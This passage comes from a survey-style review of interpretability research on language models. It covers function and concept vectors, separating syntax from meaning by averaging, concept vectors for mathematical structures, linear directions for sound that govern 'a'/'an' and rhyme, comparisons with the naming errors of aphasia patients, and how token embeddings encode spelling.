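The results still disagree somewhat. In Gemma 3 27B, Serbian sentences in the same script overlap no more than sentences in different scripts, which suggests that few features are always active in Cyrillic and never in Latin, at least at the last token. The method of Verma and colleagues should therefore find few script-specific features there. Model size may explain the difference, since their largest model has 9 billion parameters. Training data may also explain it, because models see plenty of Serbian in both scripts, whereas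 hardly anybody writes Japanese the way an automatic converter does. Applying both measures to the same model and language would help separate these explanations.

In the larger Gemma models, the representation of a sentence's meaning therefore survives a change of script fairly well. The representation of its language seems to survive much less well, although one might have expected that to be independent of script too.

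### From function vectors to concept vectors

The format of a question can change while its language and script stay the same. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually answer "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. A multiple-choice question can test the same relation by asking for the opposite of "clean", but the right answer is then the letter of an option.

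Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the task to the end of the first kind of prompt. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they scrambled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small", and ran the model on these uninformative prompts while replacing one head's output with its average. A head's causal effect is how much this replacement raises the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it comes from 10 heads.

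Adding a function vector to the hidden state at the last token makes the model perform the vector's task without any examples. Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means" with the opposite of x in 55% of cases, against 1.5% without it. Todd and colleagues tested 20 other prompt layouts without examples, and the vector raised average accuracy from 6% to 40%. They concluded that function vectors are robust to changes of context. However, these layouts varied the labels and separators around the words, and none turned the task into multiple choice.

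Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made that larger change. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple" to "fruit"), cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple choice in English. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

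Opiełka and colleagues found the function vector heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues had done, but over all three formats. They then chose a separate set of heads by similarity:

1. Run the model on 1,050 prompts, 50 for each relation in each format, and save the head's output at the last token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Measure how well these similarities correlate, by rank, with a table that has a 1 wherever two prompts share a relation and a 0 everywhere else.

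A head gets a high score if its output for a French antonym prompt resembles its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt and differs from its output for prompts about plurals. Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the sum a concept vector.

The two methods pick out mostly different heads. In Llama-70B, the top 20 heads by causal effect and the top 20 by similarity have none in common, and in the other three models they share between one and four. The lists overlap more further down the rankings. In Llama-8B, the top 100 lists share 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

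### What a right angle between formats means

In Llama-70B, a relation's function vector from open-ended prompts is nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors group mainly by relation, with some trace of the format. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word instead of the letter, so the result doesn't depend on which of the two the model answers with.

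Opiełka and colleagues infer that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" instead of plain "antonym", but the cosines don't quite establish this. Function vectors from the same type of format have an average cosine of 0.90, so roughly 90% of their squared length is common to that type of prompt, which leaves about 10% for the relation and everything else. If this 10% were identical in both formats and the parts due to format were at right angles, the cosine between the two antonym vectors would still be only about 0.1. A vector that was the sum of "antonym" and "multiple choice" would therefore look much the same in this test as one that fused the two. One could tell them apart by first subtracting each format's average over all seven relations, which would remove the common part, as the abstraction score does.

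Patching between formats somewhat supports the idea of a sum. Opiełka and colleagues averaged head outputs over prompts in one format and patched them into scrambled prompts in another. In Llama-70B, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 when its output moved from French to English prompts, and by 0.23 when it moved from multiple choice to open-ended English. Part of the multiple-choice output is evidently usable in another format. The effect from open-ended English to multiple choice was only 0.02, perhaps because the model then also has to find the right letter.

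None of the top concept vector heads had a large effect in these experiments. But the method patches one head at a time, and these heads, like the filter heads, may matter only as a group.

### Steering with "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested what each kind of vector does when added to a hidden state. They wrote prompts in which some examples give the opposite of an English word and others give its French translation. Without an added vector, the models tend to translate. When the last word was "salty", Llama-70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector from each of the three formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

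| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. The opening bracket comes from the multiple-choice prompts, where answers look like "(d)". The function vector therefore carries the format of its source along with the relation, or even instead of it, while the concept vector leads to "sweet" each time.

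In general, function vectors have the larger effect when the source and the new prompt have the same format, but often lose it when the formats differ. Concept vectors have smaller but steadier effects, and they don't seem to be tied to one language. When Opiełka and colleagues took an antonym concept vector from English prompts and added it to Spanish ones, it pushed Llama-70B towards the Spanish antonym. Function vectors from Spanish prompts, however, made French translations more likely in the original test, almost as much as those from French prompts did, so they apparently carry a general signal for "answer in a foreign language".

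Concept vectors can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but can rarely introduce one. In an earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) steered Llama-70B with no examples in the prompt. Function vectors worked 58% of the time and concept vectors 2%. The more abstract representation was therefore less reusable, at least if reuse means starting a task without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vector heads may recognise a relation, which function vector heads then carry out. They also consider that concept vectors may belong to a backup mechanism with little role in ordinary answers. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

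The 2025 paper also found no concept vector for "next" and "previous". It tested these relations with familiar lists, such as Monday to Tuesday, and with made-up rows in which the model had to give the word or letter just before or after an asterisk. No head in the Llama 3.1 models had a similarity score above 0.16 for these relations, while the best head for antonyms, categories and translation reached 0.75. Llama-70B still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions correctly, so it must have other ways of solving them. On puzzles that require the next letter, its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero once 10 letters were out of order. The model seems to have memorized particular lists rather than learned a general idea of "next". However, being next in the week and being next to an asterisk are arguably different relations that share an English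 word, and the search would have missed a nonlinear representation.

### Separating meaning from syntax by averaging

Function vectors and concept vectors both rely on averaging over many prompts, which is meant to keep what the prompts share and cancel the rest. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, apply this idea to whole sentences. They mainly study DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and report similar patterns in Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

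"The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same sequence of parts of speech and unrelated meanings. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with this sequence should leave mostly their syntax. For meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The English original was not part of the average. They call each average a centroid, and remove a centroid c from a sentence vector x by subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

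x′ = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c

The result x′ is at right angles to c. Acevedo and colleagues then checked how similar the model's vectors remained for English paraphrases and for sentence pairs with the same syntax. Two sets of sentences count as similar if paired sentences have matching nearest neighbours within their own sets.

Before any centroid is removed, the similarity between paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 is low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and drops clearly only at the last layer. The similarity between sentences with the same syntax is high from the start, and stays above 0.7 in every layer when the vectors of the last few tokens are joined end to end. Removing the centroid of the translations greatly reduces the similarity between paraphrases in the middle layers. Since that centroid includes no English, the model must represent part of an English sentence along a direction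 it also uses for translations, including those in Arabic and Chinese script.

Removing the meaning centroid barely affects the similarity of syntax, and does no more damage than removing the centroid of some other sentence. Removing the syntax centroid does lower the similarity of paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues therefore suggest that syntax is the more independent of the two, but this asymmetry depends on how one measures it. A linear probe for the sequence of parts of speech kept its accuracy of 85% after the removal of meaning and fell to 10% after the removal of syntax. To test meaning, they counted how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest of all the paraphrases. The rate was 85% before any removal and 66% without the meaning centroid, but it rose slightly, to 90%, without the syntax centroid.

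The 66% also shows that most of the information that identifies a paraphrase remains after the removal. In the middle layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence vector. The rest may be lexical detail, or meaning and syntax that a simple average doesn't capture. The sentences had at most ten words, and Acevedo and colleagues did not test how removing a centroid changes the text the model writes.

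### The limits of an average in mathematics

An average over texts about one concept also keeps any vocabulary those texts share. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, examined this in mathematics, where definitions fix exactly how concepts relate. Each of Gangloff's concept vectors is the average hidden state at the last token of up to 90 short texts about a concept, minus the average over all 201 concepts. Opiełka and colleagues instead built their concept vectors from attention heads. Gangloff tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three of them versions of DeepSeek-R1.

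Unlike closeness, inclusion between mathematical structures has a direction, since every group is a monoid but not every monoid is a group. Gangloff arranged about a hundred structures in a graph of such inclusions and asked whether the vectors reflect inclusion or closeness. The test projects the texts about one structure onto the vector of another. A score of 1 means the texts fit the other structure as well as its own texts do, and 0 means they fit it no better than an average text.

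The vectors reflect how close structures are in the graph. In the 7-billion-parameter R1 model based on Qwen, a text about one structure scores an average of 0.42 on a more general structure three steps away and 0.26 on one five steps away. But texts score no higher on a structure that includes theirs than on an unrelated one at the same distance. If the vectors reflected inclusion, texts about groups should also fit "monoid" better than texts about monoids fit "group". This held for 54% to 59% of 520 such pairs, depending on the model and layer, which is compatible with chance.

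Even closeness may reflect vocabulary. Gangloff built the same kind of vectors from simple word statistics, without a language model, and they showed the same decline with distance. The decline disappeared from the models' vectors once Gangloff subtracted what the word statistics could explain. The word statistics were also better at recognising a text's concept. A text on the right concept outscored another text 98% of the time with word statistics, compared with 72% to 79% of the time with the models' vectors in the middle and later layers.

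Steering with these vectors has little effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the vector of a more general concept to a text about a narrower one raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to about 0.7 per 100 words. This worked only in a narrow range of strengths, above which the text became incoherent, and a second model did not rate the steered texts as more relevant to the concept. Gangloff compared each concept vector with the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. For most mathematical concepts, the two were almost at right angles, with a median cosine of 0.01 to 0.02. For 48 emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 to 0.09, still small but enough to make the name considerably more likely.

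The models nevertheless represent the direction of inclusion. S₃, the group of all ways to reorder three objects, is a group but not an abelian group, so "S₃ is an abelian group" is a near miss. Gangloff trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones and tested it on structures absent from its training data. The probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The same probe applied to word counts did worse than chance.

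A vector made by averaging can also capture membership if it is built from different texts. Gangloff took questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?", read the hidden state at the object's name, and subtracted the average for objects outside the structure from the average for objects inside it. On new objects, this membership vector ranked members above non-members 82% to 89% of the time, while the ordinary concept vector stayed near 50%. The membership vector also did well on most longer texts about the objects, but it got at most two of six hard comparisons between a member and a closely related non-member right.

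## What do models know about how words sound?

Text-only language models never hear words, and their tokenizers hide even the letters, yet they write rhyming couplets and put "an" before "hour". Researchers have found linear directions for sound in several of these models. These directions affect what the models write, but each seems to be used in only some of the tasks for which a person would use the same knowledge.

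### How text gives away pronunciation

Text contains several clues to how a word sounds, each revealing a different part of its sound. English writers put "an" before a word only if it begins with a vowel sound. Poets and songwriters pair words that rhyme, dictionaries transcribe pronunciations, and alphabetic spelling is a rough guide to sound. For example, the phrase "an event" shows how "event" begins, and a rhyme with "tent" shows how it ends. A model could learn these facts separately without ever connecting them.

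Early benchmark results are compatible with this. *PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) tested six models. GPT-4 transcribed 52% of common words correctly into phonetic symbols, and Claude 3 Sonnet 53%. Claude 3 Sonnet counted the syllables in a sentence correctly 55% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4 and 90% for a human. All six models transcribed common words more accurately than rare ones, as one would expect if they had learned many pronunciations word by word. These models are long outdated, and benchmark scores can't show what a model represents internally.

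### The direction behind "a" and "an"

A probe that separates "apple" from "banana" may be detecting only the first letter, not the first sound. A test can distinguish the two by using words like "hour" and "heir", which begin with a consonant letter but a vowel sound, and "university" and "one", which do the opposite. Kim and Lee (2026) built their test on such words in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* They studied Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters each, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion.

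To label the tokens, they counted how often each token follows "a" and "an" in up to 500,000 English Wikipedia pages. They kept tokens that follow either article at least 30 times and follow the same one at least 95% of the time. Then they trained a linear probe on the embeddings of the roughly 9,000 tokens whose first letter agrees with the article, and tested it on the few dozen whose first letter suggests the wrong article.

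The probe classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen, and 49 of 50 in Gemma. Qwen's two misses were "heir" and "honors". These test sets are small, but a probe that classified words by their first letter would have misclassified every word.

The information lies along one direction, d. Kim and Lee removed each embedding's component along d and trained new probes on what was left. Linear probes did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A small neural network, which could have picked up non-linear traces, fell from at least 98% accuracy on the exceptions to between 49% and 54%, where chance is 50%. This result is unusually clean, because probing studies often find that a second probe can still recover a property after the first direction is removed.

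What d represents is less certain, because the labels come from the use of articles and not from recorded pronunciations, a limitation Kim and Lee acknowledge. A direction for "goes with 'an'" would pass the same test as a direction for "begins with a vowel sound". The narrower direction would also help the three models predict tokens, because they use the same table of vectors for input and output. To score a possible next token, such a model multiplies its final hidden state by that token's embedding. After "an", it has to raise the scores of thousands of otherwise unrelated tokens. A direction that they all share is a simple way to do this, and it would require no general representation of sound.

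### Invented tokens

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a "wug" and asked what two of them would be called. Nobody could have memorized "wugs", so a child who gave the right answer must have applied a rule.

Kim and Lee ran the same kind of test on tokens. They drew 500 random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real tokens, removed the component of each along d, and added back a chosen amount α:

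z(α) = z̃ + α·d

Here z̃ is the vector without its component along d, so all versions of one invented token differ only in α. Kim and Lee put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked the model to translate the sentence into English, and began the translation with "I saw". The Chinese sentence doesn't indicate whether the next word should be "a" or "an".

When α had the average value for words that begin with a consonant sound, the models chose "a" for almost all the invented tokens. At the average value for words that begin with a vowel sound, they chose "an" for most of them. The preference for "a" was stronger, probably because far more English words take "a".

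The invented tokens differed substantially from real ones. Their cosine with the nearest real token averaged between 0.17 and 0.24, compared with about 0.7 between a real token and its nearest neighbour. The models can't have memorized an article for a token that never occurred in training, so they must apply the same direction, d, to any word. In that sense, d is abstract across words. It is also more than an output label, because in this experiment the models read it from a token in the prompt and use it several positions later.

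### Choosing the article before the noun

Normally there is no noun in the prompt to consult, since the article comes first. The model could pick an article and then find a noun to fit, or it could anticipate the noun. To find out which, Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the final hidden state one position later, from which the model predicts the next word:

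F(h) = W h + b

In "Steel appears in Multiversity as a member", the map is used to predict "member" from the state at "as". In the late layers, the target word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. However, Kim and Lee kept only sentences in which the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the word after it, so the 90% applies to nouns that were easy to predict.

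They then inverted the map W. Because they had required W to preserve lengths and angles, its inverse is its transpose, so Wᵀd is the direction in the earlier state that corresponds to d in the forecast. They set the state's component along this direction to its average value for the other article. At the best layer, this flipped the choice in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has separate input and output tables, the average was 86%.

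The flips don't quite prove that the noun determines the article. They occur only in the last layers, where the hidden state probably already contains the model's choice of article. Choosing "an" makes a noun like "accountant" more likely, so a map trained to predict the noun would use that choice. Wᵀd might then partly represent the choice of article, and changing that choice would flip the article whether or not the model had anticipated a noun.

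Two other studies avoid this problem because they intervene on the planned noun. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They found features using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what a layer computes. Features for "accountant" were active before the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made it more likely in cases where a model had wrongly preferred "a". The effect was much weaker when they held all other features fixed, so the planned noun seems to act largely through later features that promote the article.

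Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably in these experiments, and the models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". This doesn't contradict Kim and Lee's results from small models, because Kim and Lee discarded the sentences in which a model chose the wrong article.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, added a vector at the question mark to change a model's planned answer, for instance from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, this also shifted the balance between "an" and "a" before the noun appeared. Together, these results make it likely that models often choose the article to fit a noun they have anticipated.

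### Four other languages

Many languages have words or endings whose form depends on a neighbouring sound. Kim and Lee repeated the experiment with invented tokens in four such languages, using a model developed for each.

| Language | Model | Choice | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | object particle "eul" or "reul" | whether the noun ends in a consonant |
| Turkish | Trendyol-LLM-8B-T1 | "-de/-te" or "-da/-ta" (in, at) | whether the preceding vowel is a front or back vowel |
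| Italian | Minerva-7B | "un" or "uno" | which consonants the noun begins with |
| French | Lucie-7B | "le/la" or "l'" | whether the noun begins with a vowel sound |

In each language, changing the invented token along a single direction shifted the model's choice from one form to the other. In Italian and French, where the noun comes second, steering the forecast also worked, flipping 66% of choices in Italian and 75% in French.

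The mechanism is therefore not limited to English. But Kim and Lee learned each language's direction in a different model, so the results don't show that any model uses one representation of "begins with a vowel sound" for both English and French. Korean and Turkish spelling also show the relevant sounds quite directly, so in those languages the direction may follow letters rather than sounds.

### Asking about the sound directly

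A person who says "an hour" can also tell you that "hour" begins with a vowel sound. Kim and Lee tested whether d plays a part in both abilities. They put the invented tokens into the English phrase "the ..." and asked the model a yes-or-no question, "Does the noun begin with a vowel sound in English pronunciation?" In a second version, they asked about a consonant sound instead.

The same changes in α that had switched the article now had weak, inconsistent effects and did not steadily shift the model towards the right answer. Kim and Lee suggest that the two abilities come from different evidence. A model can learn which article to use from the many places where "a" or "an" precedes a word, but it has to learn statements about sounds from texts that discuss pronunciation.

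The format of the question may also be to blame. Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compared ways of testing 17 models on sentence stress, such as whether "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?" All of them gave the appropriate sentence a higher probability more often than chance. The small models did poorly when asked about the same sentences, and yes/no questions generally worked less well than a choice between two sentences. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking for a choice worked much better than comparing probabilities. Kim and Lee put yes/no questions to models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, where one would expect this method to fail. It would help to know how well these models answer the same question about "hour" and "apple", because if they can't, their answers about invented tokens are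 weak evidence about d.

The invented tokens also lack almost everything else a model may have learned about a real word, including its spelling and any transcription of it. The experiment therefore shows that d alone is not enough to answer the question. A model could still use d together with other information when the question is about a real word.

Larger models may do better, but a model can answer a question about language well without using the knowledge it writes with. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. Asking the models questions and measuring their probabilities both gave accurate results. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than we would expect from the answers of another model with nearly the same knowledge.

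### Rhyme in a small Llama model

Rhyme depends on more of a word's sound than the choice of article does, because it involves the last vowel and everything after it. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for this information in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes, or basic sounds, a word contains from its token embedding. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for the same probe trained on random embeddings. The 42% must come from memorized words or the scoring method, so only the gap between the two figures is evidence that the embeddings contain information about sound.

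This probe has no test like the one on "hour" and "university", so it may be mapping letters to likely sounds. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* reduces this problem for rhyme by using word pairs whose last three letters differ. The probe also ignores phoneme order, so "cat" and "tack" count as the same.

Each row of the probe's weights is a vector for one phoneme, and McLaughlin and colleagues used these phoneme vectors to change rhymes. They asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet" and altered the word's embedding E:

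E′ = E + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ and μ are the vectors for the vowels in "leet" and "let", and c is the strength of the change. As c grew, the model's predictions moved from words with the first vowel to words with the second. With "store", a small change towards the vowel in "let" produced words with the vowel in "leet" instead. Both cases are illustrations. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the predictions tend to switch in this way, but give no success rate over many words.

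McLaughlin and colleagues measured which components carry information about a word's sound to the output. They used activation patching between prompts for words that don't rhyme with each other, such as "clean" (where the model answers "keen") and "track" (where it answers "back"). A score of 0 means that patching a component has no effect on the model's preference between the two answers, and 1 means that it accounts for the whole difference. Head 13 in layer 12 scored 0.48, the next best component 0.19, and the average component 0.002. At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word to be rhymed, and they call it a phoneme mover head.

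They also mapped the head's output directly to the tokens it makes more likely. For "plush" these included an Arabic letter for "sh", and for "clean" a Hindi syllable that sounds like "een". This suggests that the head represents sound independently of script, but the evidence is only a handful of examples.

In a manual check of 100 prompts, the model had a correct rhyme among its ten most likely tokens in 55 cases, and in all 55 the head's output consisted largely of similar-sounding tokens. The output was equally coherent in another 25 prompts where the model found no rhyme, so delivering the sound seems to be necessary for this task but not sufficient.

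Two heads in layer 14 attend to the same word as this head, and the model could still rhyme as long as any one of the three remained active. With all three switched off, it no longer gave a rhyme as a single token and instead assembled one from pieces, such as "l" and "ush" to rhyme with "plush". These attempts rhymed only some of the time.

The paper's most eye-catching result is a chart of the model's vowels, made by projecting the phoneme vectors onto the few dimensions along which the head's output varies most. Vowels formed at the front of the mouth tend to lie on one side and back vowels on the other, as in a phonetician's chart, although several vowels are out of place. This too is an illustration, because the paper doesn't measure how well the two charts agree. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial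 Neural Networks*, report such a measure for Wav2Vec 2.0, a model trained on recordings of speech. The distances between its vowel representations had a rank correlation of 0.75 with differences in how speakers form the vowels, up from 0.2 before training. Because Wav2Vec 2.0 learns from audio, this result is not evidence about models trained only on text.

Work on larger models supports the idea that rhyme has its own representation. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. These features can be active for several spellings of a sound. In the larger models, replacing them at the end of a line with those for another rhyme made the next line end in that rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

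Maar and colleagues changed the rhymes that models produced by adding a single vector. In most of their models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect in four example couplets, but the same heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. The rhyming words in this study mostly ended in the same letters, so spelling may explain some of the method's success.

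### Errors that patients make and models don't

If sound plays a general part in how a model chooses words, a damaged model should sometimes confuse words that sound alike. People sometimes do this after a stroke. A patient with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, may call a picture of a cat "mat", which sounds similar, or "dog", which is related in meaning. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of 88 such patients with those of LLaVA 1.6, a model that combines an image encoder with the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna.

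The patients named 175 pictures. To imitate brain damage, the experimenters multiplied some of the model's weights by random factors. They varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise, and collected about 37 million answers. For each kind of response, they checked whether the pictures that produced it most often in patients also did so in the model. The table gives the rank correlations, with examples for a picture of a cat.

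| Response | Example or description | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | "chair" | 0.44 |
| Nonword that resembles the target | "cag" | 0.35 |
| No response | – | 0.42 |
| Related in sound only | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | "blint" | 0.08 |

The last two correlations are not statistically significant. The experimenters had predicted that these two would fail because LLaVA has no stage at which it assembles a word from sounds. They think a patient says "mat" instead of "cat" because similar-sounding words compete, while in the model only words with related meanings do.

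Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues infer from the model's design that it lacks information about sound, but they did not train probes to check. The results from Llama 3.2 show that a text-trained model can have such information without a built-in stage for it, so the design alone does not show that the model lacks it. A model does not need this information to name a picture, because it can go directly from the image to the token for "cat", whereas a speaker has to produce the sound to say the word.

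Even the evidence against competition between similar-sounding words is weaker than the table suggests. The 95% interval for "mat" errors runs up to 0.26 and overlaps with the interval for "dog" errors, which starts at 0.17. When the experimenters damaged single layers, the correlation for "mat" errors reached 0.27 at layer 19, although the highest of 40 correlations will be high partly by chance. The standard theory also attributes nonwords like "cag" to the sound stage, yet these errors do correlate. The experimenters suggest that words with a weak representation of meaning break down more easily in both patients and models, which is plausible, but they had made no firm prediction about nonwords. They found the correlation for correct answers again in four smaller models, but have yet to establish whether the contrast between kinds of error holds there too.

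### Available for one task and not for another

The results are consistent with each other if a representation can be linear and causal in one task but unavailable in another. This is possible in a transformer because a direction affects the output only if a later component reads it, and what an attention head reads depends on the prompt. The phoneme mover head attends to "clean" when the task is to find a rhyme, but when the model names a picture, perhaps no component retrieves the sound.

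Answering the yes/no questions also requires a harder computation than choosing the article. Let s be 1 if the word begins with a vowel sound and −1 if it begins with a consonant sound. Let q be 1 if the question asks about a vowel and −1 if it asks about a consonant. The article depends only on s, so a fixed path from d to the output is enough. The right answer to the question is "yes" when s·q = 1, and no weighted sum of s and q equals this product. The model therefore needs a component whose response to d depends on the question. Larger networks learn many such combinations, but a small model trained on millions of uses of "a" and "an" and comparatively few discussions of initial sounds may not have learned this one.

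Other evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. The filter heads that select fruit from a list score 0.041 on rhyme, although Llama-70B can pick out rhyming words. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap in Chinese, whose characters indicate pronunciation much less than English letters do. The language models tested were generally better than people at writing characters in pinyin, the standard Latin transcription, but much worse at recognizing a familiar four-character idiom, such as "rén jié dì líng", when other characters with the same sounds replaced the original ones. Native speakers got nearly all of these right. In sentences with a pun, every model found the punning word more than 90% of the time but recovered the word it sounds like much less often.

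Yue and colleagues suggest that models connect words that sound alike through their transcriptions, with no direct link between the words. But finding the right word from its sound also requires searching among many candidates, so the gap could reflect the difficulty of that search. Tests based only on models' answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

An intervention on real words could show whether a model has one representation of a word's sound or several partial ones, each learned for its own kind of text. One could take "apple" in a single model, set its component along the direction d to the value for consonants, and see whether the article before it, the answer about its first sound and the response to a request for alliteration all change together. One could then do the same with phoneme vectors and rhyme.

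## What do models know about the letters in a token?

A language model receives "boat" as a token rather than as letters, but most recent models write "b o a t" when asked to spell the word. They must have learned from text how their tokens are spelled, just as they learned how words sound.

Models seem to store a token's spelling in two ways. In the first, the embeddings of all tokens that begin with b, for example, share a direction, so a probe trained on some of them would recognise the rest. This seems to happen mainly for a token's first letter. In the second, the embedding only identifies the token, and later layers supply its spelling as a memorised fact, much as they supply the capital of France.

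### Spelling a word from its embedding

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell a token given only its embedding. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly for RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% for GPT2-Medium and 40.9% for the Arabic model AraBERT-Large. It spelled none perfectly when random vectors replaced the embeddings.

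Part of this success comes from similar words, since a network that has seen "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed each test token's nearest neighbours and all forms of the same word from the training data, the three scores fell to between 16% and 20%. They also trained RoBERTa-Large starting from embeddings that already contained every token's spelling. Any advantage disappeared within the first 1,000 of about 16,000 training steps, which suggests that the model soon learns as much spelling as it needs.

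Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether a token's embedding encodes which letters the token contains. For each letter, they trained a probe, a small non-linear network, to predict from the embedding whether a token contained that letter, using a set of tokens in which half did. The average F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, was 93.7 for GPT-J's embeddings, 84.3 for GPT-2's, and about 50 for random vectors. The probes detected a token's first letter 95.2% of the time and its second 94.5%, and they still beat chance on letters ten or more places in.

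Grammar explains some of this knowledge. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can predict the letter. But probes given only grammatical categories reached an F1 of at most 61. Kaushal and Mahowald think inconsistent tokenization also contributes. The GPT tokenizer treats "dictionary" as one token after a space, but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without the space, and splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimate that a long word like this appears in over 200 different tokenizations in a large sample of text. A model that has learned the letters can connect these versions without memorising each one. In a small test with simple word vectors, splitting 5% of words at random places raised F1 from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3.

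*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that such probes can use token length as a shortcut. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, and embeddings carry information about length. The comparison with random vectors doesn't rule this out, because random vectors carry no length information. Length alone could hardly produce an F1 of 93.7, but it makes the lower scores harder to interpret.

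### Letter directions in GPT-J

In a LessWrong forum post, two researchers signing as MW and JB repeated the test on GPT-J with linear probes and got F1 scores close to those of the non-linear ones. They then trained 26 linear probes, one per letter, and predicted each token's first letter by choosing the probe direction with the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding. The predictions were correct for 98.7% of GPT-J's 46,893 alphabetic tokens, although that figure seems to include tokens from the probes' training data. GPT-J itself named the first letter correctly 96.7% of the time when given a prompt with two examples.

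To find out whether GPT-J uses these directions, MW and JB changed the embedding x of a token along the direction w of its own first letter, where w has length 1:

x′ = x − k (x · w) w

At k = 1 this removes everything that lies along w, yet GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of the tokens. This is surprising because probes could recover almost nothing about "a" and "an" once a single direction was gone. But letters have 26 directions, and an embedding usually points slightly away from the 25 wrong ones, so a reading of zero for the right letter is still the highest.

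At k = 2, where the reading becomes negative, GPT-J got 25.2% of first letters wrong. In 91% of these errors, its answer was another letter in the same token, most often the second. Its definitions were much more robust. For "hatred", GPT-J began to give "a" as the first letter at k = 2, but at k = 10 it still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. Adding the direction of a different letter made GPT-J output that letter in 94% of 300 trials, though some definitions also began to change.

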